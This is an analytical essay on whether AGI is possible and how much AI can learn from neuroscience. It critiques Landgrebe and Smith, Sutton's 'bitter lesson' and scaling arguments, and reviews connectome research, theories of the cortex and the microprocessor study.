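Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor is

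$$\tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(0.6)=1.05$$

which is a gain of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times the original amount, so the typical growth factor is

$$\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.949$$

which is a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players come out ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average.

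### From non-ergodic behaviour to impossibility

Developers train a model to make few errors on past examples, but its training score reliably predicts future performance only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and the environment are non-ergodic, so new cases will always differ from the training data and a good score does not guarantee good performance on them. They conclude that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence produces, and that AGI is therefore impossible.

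But the gamble is easy to learn even though it is non-ergodic. A player's wealth never settles down, but it always changes by the same rule. Anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out that each round is about equally likely to multiply wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, and can then calculate both the average and the typical result.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate something like this, and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems because these lack recurring patterns. In that case their argument depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity, and they would have to show that human life has too few patterns to learn from. It is reasonable to call people non-ergodic, since what happens to someone at twenty can affect the rest of their life. But people also speak languages with stable grammars, recognise the same faces for decades and live under constant gravity.

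The lack of a guarantee that a skill will carry over to new cases also doesn't make it impossible. Most drivers who learned in one city can drive well in another, for example. How well a skill carries over depends on what the old and new cases have in common, which researchers can test.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines "will not be able to cope with token sequences" absent from their training. Taken literally, this is false, because almost every long paragraph a user types is a new sequence. If they mean new problems, their own paper reports evidence against the prediction. Leading models solved roughly 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming test built partly from private code to keep the answers out of training data. Landgrebe and Smith also argue that benchmark contamination has inflated many models' scores, but concede that this would not prove their thesis.

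### Whether the argument rules out people too

Like machines, people learn from past events and apply what they learn to a changing world, so their past success doesn't guarantee future success either. Yet Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", which is what they mean by intelligence. So a non-ergodic world does not make general intelligence impossible, and they need another reason why a machine could not do what a brain does. That reason cannot be that the mind is non-physical, because they describe their position as a version of strict materialism.

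Their other reason is that the brain is itself a complex system, which nobody can model well enough to reproduce. Their book treats a software emulation of the brain as the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Rapaport (2023), a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, objects in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that this standard is far too high. An AGI does not have to match any particular brain, let alone every molecule in one, because human abilities vary a lot and an AGI only has to fall somewhere within the human range.

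Rapaport also points out that people manage with partial models of the world, and that a complete model would be useless because its detail would overwhelm the user. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers do not meet that standard, and for most purposes the cars would only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do.

In their new paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that a complete model is needed because intelligent behaviour depends on the whole system, since drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain already do harm. But the people with severe aphasia who could still do algebra or find hidden rules kept much of their ability to think despite losing the use of large areas of the brain. Even if human intelligence needed every part of the brain, it would not follow that another kind of machine needs a copy of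 each part.

Rapaport's most important objection is that "cannot" could mean either that mathematicians have no method at present for modelling complex systems fully or that such a method is logically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith assert the logical impossibility but provide evidence only that nobody has a method now. They compare their result to Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program existed, but they derive no contradiction from assuming that a modelling method exists. They instead cite physicists, including Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever exist. Rapaport notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

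Not all experts on complex systems support Landgrebe and Smith. Rapaport found that in a textbook the two rely on, Stefan Thurner and colleagues explicitly reject the view that complex systems can never be understood and describe such systems as "algorithmic". In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith write only that they "do not think" the human mind can create mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole. This is an opinion about what future mathematicians can do, though it may be right.

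### Whether a computer could simulate a brain

Landgrebe and Smith also reply to two arguments that AGI is possible in principle. One relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network could produce it. They correctly answer that the theorems show only that such a network exists, not that training would find it.

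They add that the theorems assume a fixed function, whereas the right response in human life keeps changing. This argument is less convincing. "What time is it?" has no fixed answer if the words are the only input, but it has one if the input includes a clock reading. Similarly, the right response may depend on everything that has happened so far, and a fixed function can take that history as its input. LLMs already use the earlier part of a conversation this way.

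The other argument is that brains are physical and therefore computable. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, and showed that it would have to be a quantum computer. If he is right, such a computer could do whatever a brain does, because the brain is a finite physical system. Some thinkers reject this principle, including Roger Penrose, who has proposed that human thought involves processes that no ordinary computer can carry out, even in theory. But Landgrebe and Smith do not claim that the brain is uncomputable in this sense.

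Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and not a theorem, which is true, though nobody has found a physical process that clearly violates it. They also say that simulating a brain would require the laws governing its behaviour and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their surroundings, and that nobody could ever measure all that. This is a good objection to building AGI by scanning a brain particle by particle, but it does not affect other methods. Nor does it refute the physical argument, which supports only the claim that physics does not rule out a machine with human abilities. That claim could be true even if nobody ever manages to build such a machine.

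Their remaining reply is that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, and so could not predict an open environment. But a real brain cannot predict one either, and a simulated person with a camera and a keyboard would not need to know the future to hold a job. Nor would it matter if the simulation soon diverged from the original, since a bad night's sleep would also change the original person's thoughts without making that person less generally intelligent.

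## Why some hold that AGI can be built without a theory of the mind

Many engineers think that AGI requires no model of the human mind, while Landgrebe and Smith think it would require a complete one. In the engineers' view, developers need only a way to score their attempts and a procedure that keeps whatever raises the score. People often use things they don't understand. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain.

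The best precedent for this view is natural selection, which produced human intelligence without any theory. It took hundreds of millions of years, but engineers have some advantages over it. They can aim directly at intelligence, combine unrelated designs, and copy everything one network has learned into another. Training is already a search that works without a theory of the mind. Nobody wrote the part of an LLM that multiplies numbers, and researchers still understand little of how that part works.

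### What the history of flight supports

People who hold this view often compare AI to aircraft, which fly without flapping. For centuries inventors tried and failed to copy the way birds flap. In 1799 George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings for lift and separate paddles for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both.

Yet the pioneers of flight did study birds. Otto Lilienthal, whose gliders inspired the Wright brothers, called his 1889 book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why AI Is Doomed Without Neuroscience* quotes the AI researcher David Pfau as saying that the Wrights "were obsessed with understanding how birds flew". Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards regain their balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers balanced their aircraft by twisting its wings with cables. Orville later played down what they had learned from birds, comparing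 it to learning a trick from a magician, because you see how it works only once you know what to look for.

The Wrights also needed numbers that birds could not give them. They calculated lift in pounds as

$$L = k\,S\,V^{2}\,C_L$$

where *S* is the area of the wings in square feet, *V* is the airspeed in miles per hour, and *C*<sub>L</sub> depends on the wing's shape and angle. The accepted value of *k*, which dated from the eighteenth century, was 0.005. After their 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they expected, the brothers worked out that *k* was closer to 0.0033. That error alone would have cost them a third of the expected lift. They then measured the lift of some 200 small wings in a homemade wind tunnel. The mathematical theory of lift was only just appearing, and they flew in 1903 without it.

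The Wright brothers built an airplane without a theory of birds or even a full theory of wings, but they needed hints from birds and accurate measurements. The closest equivalent in AI is research on neural networks themselves, such as measuring how performance improves with more data and computing power. Researchers can do that without studying the brain.

Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, object that aircraft designers do not aim for "bird-level" flight, whereas a major goal of AI is to match or exceed human intelligence. This is a good objection to relying on the analogy with flight. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean but cannot land on a branch, and its designers did not need it to. AGI, by contrast, has to cover the full human range, and engineers who ignore the mind might build machines that far surpass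 people at some work and fail at the rest. But defining the goal by human abilities does not determine the method. Engineers who needed a machine to land on branches might copy a bird's foot, or they might find that a camera and a clamp work better.

### The bitter lesson

AI engineers have repeatedly done better by ignoring how people think. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that general methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He supports the claim with examples from four fields.

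Most researchers in computer chess tried to program in an understanding of the game. The machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied instead on searching enormous numbers of moves. The losing researchers complained that this was not how people played. About 20 years later the same thing happened in Go. The successful programs combined search with self-play, in which they learned to judge who was winning by playing games against themselves.

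In the 1970s, the US military research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and calculate which words most probably produced the sound. Early computer vision programs looked for edges or cylinder-like solids, but neural networks that learn from large numbers of images have since replaced them.

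Sutton sees the same pattern each time. Researchers build in what they know, which helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method based on large-scale search or learning overtakes them. The cause is the falling price of computation. Suppose that built-in knowledge is worth as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, and that the price of computing halves every two years. A rival without the knowledge catches up after

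$$2\times\log_2 10\approx 6.6\ \text{years}$$

and after 20 years can afford about 1,000 times as much computation as at the start. The researchers with the knowledge can buy more computation too, of course. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks that in practice hand-built knowledge makes programs too complicated to benefit fully.

The winning programs used more human knowledge than this history suggests. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, judged positions by thousands of features that its designers had chosen with help from grandmasters. Success is also unusually easy to measure in the four fields, since a program can be scored on whether it wins the game or transcribes the recording correctly. A business strategy or a new scientific concept is harder to score.

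Sutton's argument is also limited to the contents of minds, such as our ideas of space and objects. He thinks these are too complex to write down, so developers should build in only methods that let a machine discover them. Finding those methods might still require knowing how people learn. Byrnes could accept Sutton's whole essay and still say that LLMs have the wrong learning algorithm.

### What Sutton thinks of LLMs

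Richard Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end, although people often cite his bitter lesson as a reason to expect them to keep improving with scale. After interviewing him, Dwarkesh Patel set out what he considered the best version of Sutton's position in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* (2025). It holds that LLMs cannot learn on the job, however large they get, so continual learning will require a new architecture. An agent with that architecture would learn as it went along and need no separate training phase.

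In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), Patel reports two more of Sutton's criticisms of LLMs: they use computing power inefficiently, and they depend on human data, which cannot keep growing as fast as computing power. On this view, human writing is another kind of built-in knowledge, and progress with LLMs will level off. Patel replies that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. If so, a model can start by imitating people and then learn from its own successes, as current models already do.

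Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old skills as they learn new ones, "totally curable". Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, as the brain does, compared with up to 700 watts for a single H100 chip.

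Sutton also told Sequoia Capital that he is "trying to figure out the mind", and that learning and having a goal are central to it. So Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", himself makes claims about what AGI requires, and he bases them partly on what minds are like. One can accept his history of AI without accepting his view of LLMs, because the history does not show which general method will keep improving.

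### Bodies, goals and other human traits

Chen and colleagues, who think that today's LLMs are already AGI, argue that several human traits are unnecessary for general intelligence. They point out that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and propose treating machines the same way. They argue that intelligence does not require a body, citing a brain kept alive in a vat, an alien that communicates only by radio, and Stephen Hawking. They concede that LLMs do not form independent goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They also concede that LLMs need far more data than children do, but argue that slow learning does not make the resulting ability any weaker, just as a chess master who took ten years to learn the game can play as well as one who took a year.

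Philosophers and other readers criticised these arguments in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* at Daily Nous. Daniel Story noted that the essay defines general intelligence by the cognitive tasks humans can do, then dismisses the requirement for a body as human-centred bias. An alien without motor control might be intelligent yet not meet the essay's definition. The criticism is fair, but it matters only if moving a body counts as a cognitive task.

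Will Conner, who disclaimed any expertise, made a better case for embodiment. As he understands it, its defenders think intelligence requires adapting to feedback from an environment, but not a human body. That is plausible, but there are other ways to get feedback. A program that runs code, reads the error message and tries again is also adapting to its environment. It would take experiments, rather than imagined aliens, to find out whether such feedback is enough for every kind of cognitive work.

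Conner also suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. An AGI running a company would have to set intermediate goals, such as finding a cheaper supplier. It might not have to choose its ultimate goal, since most employees do skilled work toward goals someone else has set.

The comparison with the slow chess master works for skills a system already has. But some jobs regularly involve new problems with only a handful of examples to learn from, and a system that needs thousands of examples could not do those jobs. Elisa Freschi thought the contrast with children showed that a baby recognises patterns while an LLM relies on quantity. Even if she is wrong about the mechanism, AGI needs to be able to learn quickly.

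Tim Maudlin rejects the essay's method. He thinks that when a person answers well, our knowledge that a human brain produced the answer is part of our evidence that the person is intelligent. He compares this to judging at a glance that fruit in a grocery store grew on a plant. A glance is no longer enough if you know that people have been making convincing imitations. Maudlin also admits that we do not understand how our own brains produce such answers.

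His argument is about whether to call a machine intelligent. If AGI is defined by ability, a machine that could do all the work would qualify, however it worked inside. But examiners can test only a sample of the work, and they assume that a candidate who passes can do the rest. Long experience makes that assumption much safer for people than for a new kind of machine.

### Whether a missing piece means a long wait

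In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander argues that even if LLMs do not become AGI, it does not follow that AGI is far off. He thinks this holds even if AGI needs an advance as big as the transformer, the 2017 network design behind LLMs, or as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *T* years will probably last about *T* more. One version of the rule that reproduces his figures is

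$$P(\text{wait longer than } t)=\frac{T}{T+t}$$

| Advance needed | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| As big as deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander emphasises the 25% chances, which are enough to show that AGI may not be far off even if it needs a new paradigm. But the same formula also gives a one-in-four chance, shown in the last column, that the next advance as big as deep learning comes after 2074. Alexander thinks the wait will be shorter than the formula suggests, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI will increasingly help them.

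The rule also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, a 1967 neural network, and 2010. Someone who applied the rule in 1976 would have expected to wait about nine more years and would have waited 34. Backpropagation, the method for training deep networks, became influential in 1986, and adding it to the list would split that gap in two. A more serious problem is that the rule estimates when the next big advance will come, and that advance may not be the one AGI needs.

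He also expects that if scaling stopped working, companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already know about, and progress would then resume with all the computing power they have built up. The history of deep learning gives this some support, since neural networks were an old idea that succeeded once computers were fast enough. But progress would resume that quickly only if one of the existing proposals works.

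### What AI took from the brain, and what it could still take

Alexander expects AGI to use neural networks because the brain is one, and AI's neural networks began as a theory of the brain. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that this theory, published by McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, is "complete rubbish" as an account of how nervous systems are wired. Engineers still found it useful. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections in the brain strengthen with use, which inspired the perceptron of 1958, a machine that learned by adjusting the weights of its connections. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel then found that cells in a cat's visual system respond to increasingly complex features, from lines to whole images. A simplified version of their model is central to convolutional networks, which Sutton counts among the successes of general methods.

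Later advances drew less on biology. According to Quanta Magazine, backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and the much deeper networks of the 2010s depended on faster parallel calculation. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, who thinks AI can still learn from the brain, writes in Asterisk that the transformer took little from it. He says neuroscience contributed more to DeepMind's 2013 Atari player, which learned partly by replaying past experience, as the hippocampus seems to do.

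The Atari-playing program also learned from the difference between predicted and actual reward. In the 1990s, researchers recognised that some dopamine neurons signal a similar difference. They knew what to look for because Sutton and others had already developed the algorithm.

In The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026), Renato Duarte used citations to trace the exchange between the two fields. He found a growing but narrow connection, in which AI mostly takes classical concepts from neuroscience. Two replies listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page suggest that he underestimates how much AI has drawn from neuroscience. One points out that people also carried ideas between the fields. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, took his first degree in experimental psychology. The other notes that many design choices in current AI resemble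 supposed properties of the brain. This resemblance is weaker evidence of influence, because engineers can arrive at a similar design independently.

David Sussillo has worked as a computational neuroscientist at Stanford and for almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta. *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), an interview with him in The Transmitter, presents AI as more likely to help neuroscience in the short term than the reverse, though neuroscience may still contribute to AI in the long term.

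Srikanth Ramaswamy's group found in preliminary work that networks learned better when their artificial neurons fired at different rates. The group also thinks that an equivalent of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust large parts of the brain at once, could help networks learn continually. Ramaswamy told Quanta Magazine that too much biological detail would require a lot of computing power.

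Marblestone would look at training signals instead. He thinks evolution gave the brain many specialised rewards, such as those that lead young squirrels to be interested in acorns, and that AI researchers have barely explored such rewards. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) makes a related proposal for AI safety, based on how a few basic wants keep control of a much larger cognitive system.

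Companies do hire neuroscientists, and Semafor's *Now hiring neuroscientists for AI* names energy efficiency and interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, as the areas where their research is most relevant. But AGI does not require greater efficiency or safety unless the costs or risks would otherwise stop people from building it. The work on continual learning is more likely to supply a missing ability, though nobody has shown that the brain's way of learning continually is the only one.

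### What trial and error would have to find

Engineers who do without a theory of the mind assume that trial and error will find whatever AI still lacks. For that to work, the trials must be quick and informative. One of the neuroscientists in Semafor's report, who now works on Meta's recommendation algorithms, likes being able to make a tiny change and measure at once whether people prefer the result. Developers cannot measure as quickly whether a system would run a company well for five years. They have to use shorter tests, and a change that improves the scores may not improve the ability they care about.

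Partial solutions also have to be visibly better than nothing, or researchers will discard them. The stages of the brain's evolution had to be useful to an animal, but they might not raise a machine's score on a coding test.

Finally, researchers have to explore the right approaches. A podcast with Sussillo, *Meta NeuroScientist SHOCKED Me*, raises the possibility that the field is locked into transformers and the chips that run them. A new design that ran badly on those chips would do poorly in early trials even if it were better in principle. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Poggio Lab that some people hoped for a while that long-term memory would need no separate solution, because developers could keep lengthening the text a model can consult at once. That hope kept them from looking for other solutions. He is sure that just making transformers larger will not solve every problem.

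The usefulness of brain research depends partly on how much time and computing power it takes to test an idea. If researchers can test a thousand ideas without much of either, they lose little by ignoring biology. But when each serious test takes months on the largest computers, a finding about the brain that ruled out most of the candidate ideas could save years, provided it was correct.

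## How well the brain's production of intelligence is understood

Brain research can save AI developers time only where neuroscientists have reliably worked out how the brain produces intelligent behaviour. They know most about the brain's smallest parts. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the electrical pulses, or spikes, that travel along a squid's nerve fibre, and similar equations describe single neurons in other animals fairly well. How neurons are organised into larger units is less well understood. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether they form a neat hierarchy like those in a computer chip. In The Transmitter's *Brains aren’t computational machines, so what are they?* (2026), two neuroscientists and a philosopher debate whether brains compute at all.

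### Wiring diagrams and what they predict

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a nearly complete one for the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 synapses. Forty years later, nobody can predict most of the worm's behaviour from it. Francesco Randi and colleagues found one reason in 2023, when they used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. Signals often didn't spread as expected from the wiring, partly because neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with.

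The fruit fly is the largest animal with a complete connectome. A consortium published a map of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons, in 2024, according to the Chinese news report *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026). In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) explains that researchers stained the brain with heavy metals, cut it into thin slices and imaged them with an electron microscope. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, the human brain would take about 20 million person-years, though better software should reduce that a lot. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a map of the male fly, made with the Janelia research campus and others. It has about 166,700 neurons and includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

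Researchers have mapped the detailed wiring of only fragments of mammalian brains. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and roughly 500 million synapses. The researchers had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films, so they could compare wiring with activity. Neurons that responded to similar things were more likely to connect. This statistical rule is useful, but a piece of visual cortex produces no behaviour by itself for researchers to predict. AI models can predict how such neurons will respond to new films. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists disagree about whether this helps explain the brain.

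The best predictions of behaviour come from the fly. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not how strong they are, how long a signal takes or how the receiving neuron reacts. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) filled these gaps about as crudely as possible. As Mineault explains, they gave every neuron in their simulation the same settings, and set the strength of the connection from neuron *j* to neuron *i* to

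$$w_{ij}=c\,A_{ij}$$

where *A* is the number of synapses, with a minus sign if neuron *j* inhibits others, and *c* is a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to the motor neurons that a fly uses to extend its mouthparts and feed. It's impressive that so crude a model works at all, although feeding on sugar is close to a reflex.

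Researchers at Janelia and the University of Tübingen went further with vision. They built a network with the wiring of the fly's visual system and had it detect moving objects in videos. Its predictions for individual neurons matched recordings from real flies. In November 2026, according to 许, Janelia's Mason McGill presented an extension of this approach to walking. The team connected each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the neurons that contract it, and connected thousands of bristles and other sensors to their own neurons. When the team prompted the simulated fly to walk left or right, a group of neurons running from the brain to the nerve cord behaved much as they do in living flies. Activating those neurons while the simulated fly walked forward made it turn.

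Realistic walking alone would have been much weaker evidence. In *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026), a team at the University of Washington connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body. Worms have no legs, so the team used reinforcement learning to train an artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, but the team calls the result "biologically meaningless". The trained network had evidently made up for wiring that has nothing to do with legs.

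The same doubt applies to *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, in which Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller with a real fly's wiring. The controller learned from less experience than networks with other designs, which is some evidence that the wiring is useful, but not that the controller uses it as a fly does. The Janelia team avoided part of this problem by comparing activity inside the simulation with activity inside real flies.

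After the male fly connectome came out, people posted videos of it playing Doom and the rhythm game Beat Saber. The creator of the Beat Saber demonstration said it had overtrained on a single track and could not play others. Mineault thinks a full loop from sensation to movement in an intact connectome is still a research problem. Flies are also a favourable case, because their wiring varies little between flies and determines much of what their neurons do. In the mammalian cortex, learning determines more of what neurons do, so researchers would learn less from a map of the connections about how the animal came to behave as it does.

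### Rival accounts of what the cortex computes

The physical brain is the best understood of Marr's three levels, and the algorithms are probably the least understood. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, calls neuroscience "data-rich but theory-poor". There are many theories of the cortex, but none is generally accepted.

One of the most influential is predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999. In their model, higher areas predict the activity of lower areas, and the lower areas send back only the errors. If *x* is the activity in a lower area, *r* is the higher area's current interpretation and *W* turns an interpretation into a prediction, the error is

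$$e = x - Wr$$

The brain reduces *e* by changing *r* within a fraction of a second, and by changing *W* more slowly as it learns.

Jeff Hawkins and his company Numenta proposed the thousand brains theory. Hawkins thinks the cortex has about 150,000 columns, each of which learns its own models of whole objects. A column keeps track of where its input is on the object, much as other cells track an animal's position in a room. The columns then combine their results to identify the object, which Hawkins calls voting. In this theory, someone who grasps a cup in the dark can recognise it at once because the columns for several fingers reach the same result.

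Reinforcement-learning accounts make reward central. The error that matters is the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now has reason to expect:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

*R* is the reward just received, *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*′) are the future rewards expected before and after the latest step, and γ, usually a little below 1, discounts later rewards. Wack (2026) applies this approach to the whole brain and proposes four levels of vertebrate intelligence (rodent, primate, human and cetacean), each with a different architecture for sending feedback signals.

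Overmann proposes that the cortex and the cerebellum both store information as sets of active neurons and retrieve it by matching part of a set, and that learning switches connections on instead of adjusting their strengths. The core algorithm fits into 50 lines of code, which he considers a strong indication of biological plausibility. But a short program is easier to invent than a long one, whether or not the brain works that way.

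These accounts explain the same experiment on mice differently. Georg Keller and colleagues (2012) had mice run on a ball through a virtual corridor that moved past at their running speed. When the researchers briefly froze the corridor, some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly. In predictive coding, these neurons signal the error between the motion the mouse expected and what it saw. Hawkins's theory can explain the response without separate error neurons. A correct prediction prepares a few cells, which fire first and silence their neighbours, but after a wrong prediction no cells are prepared, so many fire together. In a reinforcement-learning account, a frozen corridor is an error only if it changes the reward the mouse expects, so the response probably has some other purpose, such as drawing attention.

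There may be an even simpler explanation. Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem (2021) found similar responses when they stopped a moving pattern whose speed had never depended on the mouse's running. They attributed the responses to the neurons' ordinary preferences, such as for slow motion, combined with a boost from running. The cortex might also use more than one of these mechanisms. They are different algorithms, so an engineer who wanted to copy the cortex would have to know which it uses.

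### The microprocessor study

More data may not settle such disputes. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understand completely. It was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari video game console. Hobbyists had photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. This gave the chip a perfect connectome, and a simulation based on it was accurate enough to run real games.

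Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each, with nobody playing. They then imitated brain damage by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
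| No game starts | 1,560 |
| Two games fail to start | 200 |
| Only one game fails to start | 186 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, but the chip has 3,510 transistors.) Each transistor contributes to some simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that one game needs before its first picture and another does not. A researcher who knew nothing about chips might wrongly conclude from the last row that some transistors are specialised for Donkey Kong.

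Other methods also gave results that looked like findings about brains. Some transistors switched on most often when the latest point on the screen had a particular brightness, as some neurons in the visual cortex respond most to particular images. None of the five that Jonas and Kording show had a direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. As with neurons, pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, but larger groups showed strong patterns. An algorithm for finding cell types in a connectome sorted the transistors in one region into several types with different roles. The roles were partly real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

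Some analyses produced correct findings. Granger causality tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly indicated that the registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, influence the accumulator, which holds the result. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and when the chip ran Donkey Kong, it indicated communication between two parts of the instruction decoder that work independently. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory.

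None of the methods revealed that the chip works by fetching an instruction from memory, decoding it, carrying it out and moving on to the next. Many engineering students could explain this, and could also describe how transistors make up an adder and how the adder serves the rest of the chip.

Brains differ from chips in many ways. Neurons are slower, noisier and far more varied than transistors, they work in parallel on a much larger scale, and each has vastly more inputs. Brains also evolved, whereas engineers design chips. Jonas and Kording accept that these differences limit what we can learn about brains from the chip, but argue that many of them should have made the chip easier to understand, since it has one kind of part, no randomness and no missing data. Their argument is good but incomplete. Brains can often cope with the loss of single cells, so they may spread information across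 many neurons in a way that makes averages more informative than they are in a chip. And if the brain lacks a chip's neat hierarchy, the methods' failure to find that hierarchy in the chip is weaker evidence about how well they work on brains.

A better objection is that the games were poor experiments because they use many of the chip's functions at once, whereas neuroscientists try to design simpler tasks. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They think the lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly what code the chip was running, and that they could have looked for adders if they had known adders existed. Knowing what to look for helped researchers study the fly's sense of direction. In the 1990s theorists proposed that a ring of neurons could act as a compass, with a patch of activity that moves around the ring as the animal turns. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and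 Vivek Jayaraman observed such a patch in the fly's brain, and the connectome later revealed wiring that could move it.

Kerstjens and Zador take another approach in *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* They ask what program, small enough to fit in the genome, could make a single cell grow into a brain within about a year. The genome's limited capacity rules out some strategies, and the time limit rules out others, such as having nerve fibres search blindly for their targets. This approach may well explain how a brain wires itself, but explaining how it reasons is a different problem, just as a full description of a chip factory would not explain the programs that run on its chips.

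### What a decade of large projects delivered

Jonas and Kording argued against the belief that neuroscience mainly lacks data. The field's data have since grown enormously. Mineault's *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (2026) compares the results with *The Future of the Brain*, a 2014 essay collection co-edited by Gary Marcus. Many contributors were planning or running the large projects they described.

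The Allen Institute in Seattle catalogued, as it had promised, the genes, shapes and electrical properties of neurons, the connections between areas and cell types, and the responses of neurons to many stimuli. The data are now free online. Mineault concludes that an organisation with a detailed plan and a budget can generally achieve its goals. But a catalogue is an unusually easy goal to plan for, because everyone can agree in advance on when it would be finished.

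The Human Brain Project, a ten-year European effort that cost about a billion euros, had the more ambitious aim of simulating rodent and human brains. More than 100 institutions took part, and Mineault thinks its leader, Henry Markram, overpromised. Markram lost the leadership in 2015, and the project shifted partly towards building software and databases for other researchers. Reviewers at the journal eLife thought the results of one recent simulation paper from the collaboration were solid but "could have likely been obtained using a much smaller portion of the model". In the 2014 book, Matteo Carandini had already warned that putting every subcellular detail into a huge simulation was unlikely to reveal what the circuit computes. Most of those details were unknown, and the project never planned to measure them.

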